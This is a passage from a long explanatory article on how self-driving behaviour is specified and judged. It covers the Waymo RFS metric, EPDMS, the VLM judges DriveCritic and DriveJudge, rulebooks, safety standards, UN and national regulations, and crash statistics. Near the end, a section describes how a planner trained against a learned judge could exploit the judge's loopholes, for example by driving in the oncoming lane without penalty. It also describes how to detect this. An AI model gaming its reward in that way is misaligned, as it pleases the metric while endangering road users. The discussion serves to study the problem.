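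Suppose a car approaches the stopped truck at 6.2 m/s, which makes the limits three quarters of those in the table. The experts rated a roomy pass 10, waiting 9 and a pass that comes too close 6. A planner also chooses a roomy pass, but drives it more slowly. After three seconds, its car is 0.5 metres to the side of the top-rated trajectory and 2 metres behind it. Both distances are within the limits, so the plan earns 10. After five seconds, the car is 8.1 metres behind and the limit is 5.4, so m is 1.5 and the plan earns 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If neither of the other trajectories gives it more, its score is 6.6, the average of the two, whereas a planner that waited would have scored 9.

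When trust regions overlap, taking the best result can give a plan a higher score than the experts gave the same trajectory. Suppose the close pass runs one metre to the side of the roomy one at both moments. A plan that copies the close pass exactly scores 6 after three seconds. After five seconds it also lies inside the trust region of the roomy pass, where the sideways limit is 1.35 metres, so it scores 10. Its overall score is 8, although the experts gave that trajectory 6. The method on Waymo's competition page instead matches a plan with the closest rated trajectory, which would give 6. *SUV* (2026), a paper on a planner tested on the benchmark, takes the best result, as Xu and colleagues do. Papers that report RFS should state which version they used.

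The competition page also applies the minimum score of 4 only to plans outside every trust region. Under that version, a plan that matches a trajectory rated 2 scores 2, which is lower than the 4 given to a plan that turns right where all three experts' trajectories turn left.

RFS doesn't check for collisions. Its limits along the road are wide because it is hard to judge depth from camera images. If a car travelling at 11 m/s should stop 4 metres behind a truck, a plan that goes 5 metres further hits the truck but can still score 10.

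### What a rating means

*DriveCritic* objected that nobody outside Waymo could know what separates a 7 from an 8, because the company had published no rubric. Xu and colleagues have since described one, in which each trajectory starts with 10 points. Labellers take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. When a trajectory has several faults, they may take off more at their discretion.

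This answers much of the objection, but the same rating can still mean different things. An 8 may go to a car that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress, or to one that comes dangerously close to a pedestrian. Read literally, the rubric gives an 8 to a trajectory whose only fault is a collision, although the researchers treat 6 as the lowest rating for a safe and feasible trajectory. Labellers presumably deduct more than 2 points for a serious crash, but how they use that discretion isn't public, so a developer who disagrees with a rating can't tell which fault caused it.

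Two checks support the score. Xu and colleagues improved a planner in three steps that they expected to help with rare events, and its RFS rose each time, from 7.14 to 7.39. For the second check, described in the supplement to the 2026 version of the paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), Waymo's researchers had a car follow the rated trajectories in the Waymax simulator while other vehicles reacted, and scored the results on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar criteria. The trajectory that scored best on RFS also scored best in the simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for displacement error.

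That is good evidence that the experts' ratings make sense. However, the simulated car could only follow trajectories that already had ratings, so the check provides little evidence about new plans, whose scores depend on the trust regions. The simulation also penalised leaving the road, the sort of rule the researchers reject for emergencies, so the experts may have been right in some of the other 18% of cases.

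### What planners have learned to do with RFS

By late 2026 the highest published RFS on the hidden test set was 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The previous best was 8.079, in *DriveMA* (2026). *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.86, the highest in its comparison for a system trained without reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward. Progress has been slow. A planner called Poutine reached 7.986 in the 2025 competition, and the 2026 best is about 0.15 points higher, equivalent to removing one minor fault from every seventh scene. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

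*FROST-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that its developers trained directly on a version of RFS. The paper compares it with other entries, using average displacement error (ADE), which on this benchmark measures the distance from the highest-rated trajectory:

| System | RFS | ADE over 3 s | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 8.04 | 1.17 m | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 1.21 m | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 2.54 m | 3.57 m |
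| ViT-Adapter-GRU | 7.85 | 1.44 m | 2.89 m |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 1.33 m | 3.07 m |

FROST-Drive and ViT-Adapter-GRU have almost the same RFS, but over three seconds FROST-Drive strays 1.1 metres further from the best trajectory. The paper calls this an expected trade-off because the planner prioritises safe driving over copying a path. The figures fit another explanation equally well. RFS does not penalise an error of several metres along the road, so training a planner on it does not reward greater precision.

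Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between RFS and ADE across 19 entries, and concluded that the field needs RFS. The weak relationship shows that the two scores measure different things, but showing that RFS is better requires separate evidence, such as the test in Waymax.

### Pairs where lane keeping and progress conflict

RFS needs new expert ratings for every new scene. *DriveCritic* describes an attempt to replace the experts with a *vision-language model* (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. In the paper's audit, EPDMS (NAVSIM's extended score) penalised trained drivers mainly on lane keeping and progress, so the researchers searched NAVSIM for scenes where those two sub-scores might mislead.

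They collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories. Each pair contains the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a fixed library, and there are two kinds:

- In 3,289 lane-or-progress pairs, one trajectory fails lane keeping, and the other stays in lane but makes at least 0.2 less progress on EPDMS's scale from 0 to 1. The human may be on either side.
- In 2,441 progress-only pairs, the human made little progress and the alternative makes at least 0.2 more. All other sub-scores are perfect for both.

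The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded cases that were too hard to judge. The author had more than five years' experience in autonomous-driving research, but nobody checked whether a second person would have agreed with the labels. The researchers used shortcuts for the 4,564 training pairs, labelling the human trajectory as better in every lane-or-progress pair and having the language model GPT-5 label the progress-only pairs.

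Both shortcuts produce some wrong labels. In the test set, the author preferred the human trajectory in 608 of 663 lane-or-progress pairs (91.7%), and GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of the progress-only pairs. If the training set is similar, about one in eight of its labels is wrong.

The researchers then trained a VLM with seven billion parameters. It receives images from three forward cameras, an overhead map of each trajectory, the car's current motion and the two sub-scores, and picks the better trajectory. These are the results on the test pairs:

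| Judge | Agreement with the author |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| the same VLM before training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 without special training | 55.2% |
| image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| trained VLM | 76.0% |

EPDMS does worse than chance because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In a progress-only pair, it always ranks the faster trajectory higher, but the author preferred the faster one in only 199 of 503 cases. In a lane-or-progress pair, EPDMS multiplies progress by 5 and lane keeping by 2, so it scores the trajectory that leaves its lane higher only if it makes more than 0.4 extra progress. The same calculation ranks waiting at the truck above nudging past it while the car is still rolling.

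The trained VLM's 76.0% agreement is slightly below what a simple baseline would achieve. Across both kinds of pair, the author preferred the human trajectory in 912 of 1,166 cases, so a judge that always chose the human trajectory would agree with 78.2% of the labels without considering the scene. With this many pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the trained VLM may be no worse than that judge, but the result is not evidence that it is better.

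The comparison is slightly unfair to the VLM, which was not told which trajectory was the human's. When two planners are compared, there may be no human trajectory to choose. But a model can learn to recognise human driving, for example by its smoothness, and pick the human trajectory for reasons unrelated to lane keeping or progress. The most useful figure would be accuracy on the 254 pairs in which the author preferred the alternative, because a judge that had only learned to recognise human driving would get nearly all of them wrong.

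The trained VLM's verdicts also depended on the order of the two trajectories. When the researchers swapped them, the model picked the same trajectory in 81.8% of pairs and changed its verdict in the rest, about 212 pairs. A fixed formula gives the same verdict in either order. Running the model in both orders and setting aside the pairs with conflicting answers would at least show where it is unreliable.

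### A judge that selects the rules

A VLM can also misread a scene. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the DriveCritic model wrongly reported that no vehicle was blocking the road ahead. Their own judge, DriveJudge, uses a VLM to select the rules that suit the scene and ordinary code to measure how well the trajectory meets them.

The VLM sees four video frames, each with a front camera view, an overhead map and the trajectory drawn on both. It labels each of seven rules "useful" or "questionable". These are EPDMS's rules on collisions, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress and lane keeping, together with a single comfort rule. Each rule has a gate g, which is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not. The score is

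S = [product of (g·s + 1 − g)] × [sum of g·w·s] / [sum of g·w]

where s is a rule's sub-score and w its weight. The product covers collisions, drivable area and driving direction, and the sums cover the other four. When the gate of a multiplied rule is 0, its factor becomes 1, so it has no effect. When the gate of an averaged rule is 0, the rule disappears from both sums.

Suppose a car uses the oncoming lane to pass the truck, failing the lane keeping and driving direction rules. EPDMS gives this car 0 and a car that stands still 0.69. If the VLM switches off those two rules, DriveJudge gives the passing car 1 and the stationary car 7/12, or 0.58, because the stationary car makes no progress. The 0.58 assumes that comfort has a weight of 2.

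Switching off the rule on driving direction also removes the penalty for staying in the wrong lane longer than necessary. The VLM can avoid this by leaving the rule on for a trajectory that stays there too long, because it receives the trajectory before it selects the rules. But then the code may score two trajectories in the same scene by different rules, so the difference between their scores no longer comes only from the driving.

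The VLM can switch rules off but can't add any, and none of the seven rules covers traffic lights. In one clip that annotators rejected, a car drives straight through a red light. DriveJudge could give that car full marks as long as it hit nothing and kept to its lane.

### How Sun and colleagues trained and tested it

Sun and colleagues searched a public collection of more than 300,000 clips for passages where the human driver scored badly on EPDMS's rules. Annotators then answered whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. They judged only 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second clips to be failures, so people saw nothing wrong with the driving in most of the low-scoring clips.

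The researchers used the answers to label the gates for training. If people found a clip reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the correct gate for that rule was 0. Otherwise it was 1. Even with gates set from the human answers, the scores matched the annotators on 93.8% of clips. The remaining 6.2% must include any failures that no rule detects, such as the red light. If all of them were missed failures, the rules would be missing two failures in five.

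The first test measures how well a score separates reasonable clips from failures. Its main metric is the *AUC*, the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative score has an AUC of 50.

| Judge | AUC | Accuracy when a score above 0.9 counts as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9 | 84.0% |
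| VLM that gives a score directly, after training | 68.7 | – |
| EPDMS | 57.7 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 without special training | 56.6 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 without special training | 48.6 | 72.5% |

Accuracy is misleading because 76.7% of the 1,083 test clips are reasonable. Calling every clip reasonable would beat GPT-5.4's 72.5%, and DriveJudge beats that baseline by only seven points. The AUC is better evidence. The gap between 68.7 and a smaller DriveJudge's 78.0 also supports the decision to leave measurement to code. In one clip, a VLM that scored directly missed a car leaving its lane during a left turn.

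The second test uses the pairs from *DriveCritic*. Sun and colleagues removed pairs they considered ambiguous, which reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. DriveJudge agreed with 82.8% of the remaining labels, compared with 76.3% for the DriveCritic model, 70.5% for displacement error and 56.5% for EPDMS.

Displacement error always chooses the human trajectory, so its accuracy is the share of pairs whose label favours the human. An accuracy of 70.53% on the 862 pairs left after filtering means that the label favoured the human in 608 of them, down from 912 before filtering. This drop of 304 equals the number of pairs removed, so every removed pair must have had a label favouring the human.

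The original test set contained exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the author preferred the slower human trajectory. These were probably the pairs removed by the filtering, because EPDMS gets all of them wrong and its number of correct answers hardly changed, from about 483 before the filtering to 487 after it. Sun and colleagues don't mention this pattern.

If this is right, the faster trajectory is the correct answer in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. Under DriveJudge's formula, the slower trajectory in such a pair can at best tie if the VLM applies the same rules to both. The filtering would then have removed the pairs that are hardest for DriveJudge, which are the ones that test when a driver is right to hold back. A fair comparison would also report results on all 1,166 pairs.

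Training on preferences also accounts for most of DriveJudge's result. After training only on clips that people had judged reasonable or unreasonable, the smaller version agreed with 58.8% of the preference labels, close to EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs raised this to 80.6%. Learning to recognise bad driving evidently does not by itself teach a judge to choose between two acceptable trajectories.

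### Scenes chosen because the rules fail

Both NVIDIA datasets come from scenes where EPDMS and human driving disagree. They show that EPDMS is unreliable in such scenes, but not how often it is wrong overall. Suppose EPDMS agrees with people in 41% of these scenes and 95% of all others. If these scenes make up 5% of driving, its overall agreement is 92%. If they make up 30%, it is 79%. We can't determine from either dataset which figure is closer.

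The selection also makes EPDMS look weaker at separating good clips from bad ones. All the clips in the first test come from passages with a low score on some rule, so their EPDMS scores vary less than they would in an unselected sample. EPDMS could still separate clips well in such a sample.

*DriveCritic* searched only for good driving that scored low, so it left out bad driving that scored high. The paper warns that EPDMS may reward an aggressive trajectory that ignores a stop sign, but a search for low scores would not find such a case.

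There is still a strong case for studying difficult scenes. Almost any sensible specification ranks trajectories the same way on an empty, straight road, so even thousands of labels there wouldn't help determine which specification is better. Labels are expensive and most useful where specifications disagree. Xu and colleagues similarly looked for rare events, but they selected scenes by what happened in them instead of by a score's mistakes, which makes their result less one-sided.

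Researchers could keep this advantage and still estimate the overall error. They would need to record what share of all scenes their search selected, have people label a small random sample of the rest, and weight each group's error by its share of all scenes.

A result from Sun and colleagues suggests that the choice of judge may affect leaderboards less than these tests imply. They scored eight versions of existing planners on NAVSIM's standard test scenes with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. Every planner scored between 0.057 and 0.069 higher under DriveJudge, but only two adjacent planners swapped places in the ranking. Either the difficult scenes are too few to affect the averages, or the planners all handle them similarly. Sun and colleagues take the small gaps between planners under DriveJudge as a sign that the benchmark is nearly saturated, but the gaps under EPDMS are about as small.

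### Training a planner to please the judge

Sun and colleagues describe four ways to evaluate a metric but used only the two that rely on human judgement, and they name the lack of closed-loop experiments as a main limitation. DriveJudge evaluates four seconds of planned driving at a time, so it can't distinguish a short wait behind a truck from an endless one.

They also propose using DriveJudge as a reward for training planners, and *DriveCritic* makes a similar suggestion. The choice of reward can strongly affect a planner's score on Waymo's benchmark. Poutine, which was trained with RFS as the reward, reached an RFS of 7.986, while AutoVLA, a similar system trained with displacement error, reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reward, although the two systems also had different training data. But training a planner on RFS would probably raise its RFS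 whether or not its driving improved.

A planner trained with a learned judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the VLM tends to switch off the rule on driving direction whenever a stationary vehicle is in view. The planner would gradually learn that it can drive in the oncoming lane past a row of parked cars without penalty. An engineer can find a loophole in a fixed rule by reading the code, but can find a VLM's loopholes only by examining its verdicts. The VLM's accuracy on human driving reveals little about these loopholes, because human drivers were not trying to exploit them.

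Designers could remove the most dangerous loophole by fixing the gates for the collision rules at 1. In DriveJudge, the VLM is instructed that these rules always matter when there are other road users or obstacles, but it can still switch them off in the formula. To detect exploitation of the other loopholes, a team would have to run the trained planner in closed loop and show the results to people whose judgements were not used to train the judge. If the judge's score keeps rising during training but people's ratings do not, the planner has started to exploit the judge.

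## What safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

Robotaxis already carry passengers, so authorities have to decide whether and on what conditions driverless cars may use public roads, even though researchers still disagree about how to judge their driving. Regulators rely on an audited development process, a written safety argument, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and reports on what happens after launch. The main rules don't require a developer to prove that its specification is the right one.

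### Faults in a vehicle that works as designed

A car can cause a crash without any part of it failing. If its designers required too little clearance from a stopped truck, it can detect the truck, follow its specification and still hit someone who steps out. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of risk under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic malfunctions.

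Under ISO 21448, developers describe what the vehicle should do, look for ways that behaviour could cause harm, change the design where the risk is unreasonable, and test the result. Verification mainly covers known hazardous scenarios, while validation mainly looks for unknown ones. Validation in this sense does not check whether the specification requires the driving people want, so a car could pass both stages with a specification that most passengers dislike.

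The standard also gives no guidance on how to specify behaviour, although it requires developers to find insufficiencies in the specified behaviour, as Salem and colleagues point out. In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021), Collin, Bilka and colleagues proposed filling this gap with a rulebook. They worked at the joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv that became Motional, and used the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448.

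Their example resembles the truck case. A parked car partly blocks the lane on a two-way road, and the law forbids crossing the centre line. The rulebook ranks clearance first, staying in lane second and "reach goal in 0 time" third. No car can satisfy the third rule, but it makes a short delay better than a long one.

| Trajectory | Rank in a wide lane | Rank in a narrow lane |
|---|---|---|
| stops behind the parked car | 2 | 1 |
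| moves left to keep its clearance | 1 | 2, because it crosses the line |
| drives straight on, too close to the parked car | 3 | 3 |

In the narrow lane, the best trajectory under the rules is to stop indefinitely. Collin and colleagues say that developers who don't want this should revise the rules, for instance by requiring less clearance at low speed so that the autonomous vehicle can creep past the parked car. That works only if the parked car leaves enough of the lane free.

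Collin and colleagues recommend using a rulebook to rank many trajectories in many scenarios, then checking whether the rankings achieve goals such as safety, lawfulness and comfort. Developers can do this before they build the rulebook into a vehicle, which separates faults in the specification from faults in the planner. But the developer decides whether the rankings achieve the goals, and the paper proposes no independent standard such as the votes in the Reasonable Crowd.

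For verification, they suggest that a run might pass if it breaks neither of the top two rules, although the car that waits forever would also pass. For validation, they suggest counting rule violations during test drives, because frequent violations, such as coming too close to objects, will show a problem long before a safety driver has to take over. They also expect a rulebook to make behaviour in unforeseen scenarios more predictable, since the same priorities apply everywhere. They argue this without experimental evidence, and predictable behaviour can still be unwelcome if people want different priorities in different places.

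At least one standards body has acknowledged that traffic rules can conflict. Collin and colleagues report that Singapore's Technical Reference 68, from 2019, advises developers to handle such conflicts by using a hierarchy of rules and choosing the smallest violation.

### Recording sources and assumptions

An auditor who sees a car cross a solid line to pass a truck needs to know why its developers allowed that. Salem and colleagues propose a method for recording the reason behind every permitted manoeuvre:

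1. Experts collect the sources, such as the German road traffic regulations, court decisions and legal commentaries, and work out what they require in a particular scenario.
2. Engineers enter the results in an *ontology*, a machine-readable description of things and their relations. It contains the lanes, signs and road users, the available manoeuvres, and the legal source for each manoeuvre.
3. They add rules that derive the permitted manoeuvres from the facts of the scene.
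4. Software checks the whole for contradictions, and experts check whether the result meets the needs it started from.

In the main example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. It should stop for anyone who intends to cross, but what counts as intending to cross is open to interpretation, so the developers have to choose observable signs and record their choice. If the car later fails to stop for someone, investigators can trace the failure to that assumption. In the truck case, the record might include the assumption that a truck with its hazard lights on is parked rather than queuing.

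Salem and colleagues criticise rulebooks on similar grounds, because the right priority order depends on assumptions about the situation that the finished order doesn't record. Developers could keep a rulebook and fix this by documenting the reasons for each ranking. They have legal reasons to do so in the European Union, where type approval (official permission to sell a vehicle design) depends on obeying local traffic rules and a manufacturer may be liable for a defective design.

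The method has been tried on only two example scenarios. Software can show that a specification is consistent, but not that it is correct or covers every relevant situation. Salem and colleagues also acknowledge that legal scholars do not generally accept turning law into formal logic. Traceability therefore makes a specification easier to challenge, but no more likely to be right initially.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, has a narrower purpose. It gives a minimum set of assumptions about the motion of other road users that a developer's safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. Salem and colleagues note that it leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. The values chosen can greatly affect the required following distance, and a regulator can dispute them if the developer states them. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety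 (RSS), a car that could brake at 6 m/s² needed a gap of 22 metres at 72 km/h if the vehicle ahead could brake at 8 m/s². If the developer assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 14 metres.

### A model driver as the standard

UN Regulation No. 157 sets numerical criteria for competent driving. It has applied since January 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only at speeds up to 60 km/h. The difficult case is a *cut-in*, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. No car can avoid every collision caused by a cut-in, so the regulation has to define which ones count as preventable.

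One definition is a formula. Under the original text, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres past the lane marking, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This describes a car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The requirement applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

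The regulation's guidance also describes a simulated driver responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The driver notices the vehicle once it has moved 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds more. Testers simulate cut-ins with different speeds, gaps and sideways movements. The automated car must avoid any collision that the simulated driver avoids.

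At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Mattas and colleagues (2022) compared the regulation's models with RSS and with a model of their own, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles in international regulations*. Working through a single cut-in shows how such specifications can disagree. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h). A car 1.8 metres wide, travelling at 6 m/s, moves over from the centre of the next lane, which is 3.5 metres wide. For RSS, the automated car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its response starts when the other car is 30 centimetres past the marking. The smallest gaps at that moment from which each specification can avoid a collision are:

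| Specification | Other car moves sideways at 1 m/s | Other car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| formula in Regulation 157 | 11.8 m | 11.8 m |
| simulated driver | 13.2 m | 5.6 m |
| RSS response | 15.3 m | 15.3 m |

If the other car moves over quickly and the gap is 12.5 metres, a collision is preventable under the formula, but the simulated driver cannot avoid it. If the other car moves over slowly and the gap is 8 metres, a collision is unpreventable under the formula, but the simulated driver can avoid it because it has already started to brake by the time the other car is 30 centimetres past the marking. The formula does not include that extra warning time. An RSS response could also start earlier than it does in the table, which would reduce the gap it needs.

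At these speeds, RSS requires a following distance of 30 metres, so every cut-in in the table leaves the automated car too close. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible for that, as long as the automated car then brakes as required. The Joint Research Centre's model starts braking gently as the risk builds, and a later amendment to Regulation 157 allows this model as an alternative to the first simulated driver.

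This compares the specifications directly, because the scenario stays fixed and no planner is involved. It shows which one is stricter in a given cut-in, but not which is closer to what passengers or other drivers want. The reaction times in the first model came largely from Japanese research, so competent drivers elsewhere may react differently. Regulation 157 also does not apply to the stopped truck, because it covers roads where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

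### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are set out in two documents with similar requirements. The first is a new UN Regulation, which countries that use type approval, including those of the European Union, can apply. The second is a *global technical regulation* for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, and it takes effect only when a country writes it into national law.

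UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month. But the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the UN Regulation, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of countries object.

The rules combine several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the main parts of the global technical regulation:

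- The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, meaning a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. UN News says auditors have to check it.
- It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence.
- It must monitor the vehicles after launch and report on their safety.

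Simulation can repeat dangerous cut-ins thousands of times, but the simulated traffic may not behave like real drivers. Testers can check on a track whether a real car brakes as the simulator predicted. Road tests include real drivers but few emergencies. A proposal from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, so that an assessor can tell which claims need other evidence.

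Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't prescribe a fixed test for every vehicle. An approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor can review it under the global technical regulation (GTR).

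A safety case still needs measurable claims. Shinde and colleagues suggest stating each claim as a behaviour, its conditions and a criterion for success, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. For the truck, a manufacturer might claim that its car pulls out only when an oncoming driver would not have to brake hard. An assessor could check this in simulation and on a track. However, a car that always waits might also satisfy the claim, because it never pulls out.

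The UN's draft guidance, which was due for discussion in September 2026, leaves the meaning of "competent and careful" open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment to the guidance under which manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare their system with a reference driver, start from the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine the two, and "no single approach is presumed better". Data about real drivers need careful selection and interpretation. Two manufacturers could therefore justify different specifications under the same regulation, which provides no way to determine which one people would prefer.

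### National standards

The United Kingdom wrote a similar phrase into law before the UN did. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already apply a similar test to human drivers, whose driving counts as careless when it falls below what the court would expect of a competent and careful driver. But courts apply that test to a single incident after it has happened, and developers need a standard they can test against in advance.

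The UK government asked for evidence in 2025 on how to write the principles, and planned to have the full approval scheme working in the second half of 2027. The UK also tried to clarify the UN's version by proposing in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers should have to explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver. This would let others inspect their reasoning, but it wouldn't provide a number like those in Regulation 157.

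*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles and was most recently revised in March 2026. The original text includes a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers use other measures if they can show that these also rule out unreasonable risk.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without advance government approval. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. According to a 2026 Federal Register notice, many are based on technology from the 1970s and 1980s, and some requirements don't reflect today's vehicles. Researchers for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed how 81 of the standards could apply to automated vehicles, but adapting equipment rules doesn't determine how a vehicle should drive,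 such as when it may cross a lane line.

NHTSA can still act on bad driving through a recall, but only after the cars have been on the road. A recall such as Zoox's, over unnecessary lane crossings, is a much more direct judgement of behaviour than a crash rate. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the UN draft was feasible, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

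China plans more detailed requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that they will cover Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human help within their operating domain. China's mandatory standard was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on the state-run site China.org.cn. The standard includes standardised test scenarios, which would make vehicles easier to compare than separate safety cases do, but developers may tune their vehicles to known scenarios.

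| Rule | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | in force since January 2021 |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | in force since 2022, revised in March 2026 |
| UN global technical regulation | established in June 2026; each country has to adopt it |
| new UN Regulation on automated driving | not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | passed in 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |
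| Chinese mandatory standard | complete and awaiting approval in June 2026 |

### What road records add

Crash records measure harm directly and include the behaviour of real drivers. Their main weakness is that serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

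If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P = e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, n must be large enough that a vehicle with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting P to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that cars meet the EU's possible target would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for the same fleet.

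Comparisons based on less severe crashes give results sooner. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

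These differences are large, and even the lower end of the interval would be a substantial improvement. However, Waymo employees carried out the study, and the result depends on how well the human figures match the cars' routes and account for crashes that drivers never report. The distance is also too short to establish how the death rates compare. At the American average, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, and even a record with no fatal crashes would show only that the rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles.

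A crash rate measures the performance of the whole vehicle, including its sensors, brakes, planner, routes, remote support and specification. A car may hit fewer pedestrians because it sees them in the dark and never gets tired, even if its rules for passing trucks are poor. It may have an excellent crash record even if it waits behind every truck for ten minutes or occasionally crosses lanes needlessly.

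To isolate the effect of the specification, a company would have to run two otherwise identical fleets under different specifications. Suppose one specification leads to 1 injury crash per million miles and the other to 0.9. Each fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company would also have to leave everything else unchanged during the test. Collin and colleagues warn that changing the vehicle can invalidate the statistics gathered so far.

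Companies can learn more about a specification from ordinary driving than from crashes. The UN rules require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, and a company could also log every stop behind a truck, how long it lasted, and whether oncoming drivers braked when the car pulled out. These events are common enough that the company could compare two specifications within months.

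## Why no method has become the standard

A company that logged every stop behind a truck would still have to decide which outcome it wanted, such as fewer minutes lost or fewer oncoming drivers forced to brake. No method determines that choice by itself. Helou and colleagues found no consensus in 2021 and also wrote that there is no objectively best way to drive. Several explanations for the continuing lack of a standard are plausible, but some are stronger than others.

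### A benchmark score is a specification too

The most basic obstacle is circularity. A benchmark's score reflects its designers' priorities, so when a researcher uses it to choose between two specifications, the one closer to those priorities scores higher.

Suppose one specification never lets a car cross the lane line to pass the stopped truck, and another lets it pass after waiting 30 seconds. Two public scores put them in opposite orders:

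| Score | Never crosses the line | Waits 30 seconds, then passes |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, during the pass | 0.69 | 0 to 0.44 |
| CARLA 2.1, whole route | 71 at most | up to 100 |

The EPDMS figures assume the car passes at 2 m/s or more and leave out the exemption for faults the human driver also committed. EPDMS penalises driving in the oncoming lane, while CARLA penalises staying blocked. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how long people want the car to wait.

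Published results show a similar reversal. EPDMS matched nuPlan's closed-loop score far better than displacement error did, but displacement error matched more of the preference labels that Sun and colleagues used.

The comparison using nuPlan's score favoured EPDMS because the two share many rules. The comparison using preference pairs put EPDMS at a disadvantage because the pairs came from scenes where EPDMS seemed unreliable.

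Better weights don't solve the problem. When Hajieghrary and colleagues weighted all 25 of their rules equally, their planner scored 1.04 points below a replay of the human driver. Giving more weight to higher-priority rules reduced the gap to 0.52 points, and a steeper weighting reduced it to 0.41. But two of the rules are about matching the recording, and giving them any weight penalises a planner that takes a different safe path. Leaving those two rules out removes this fault, but, as Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge, people then have to agree on how to classify the rules and where to set their thresholds.

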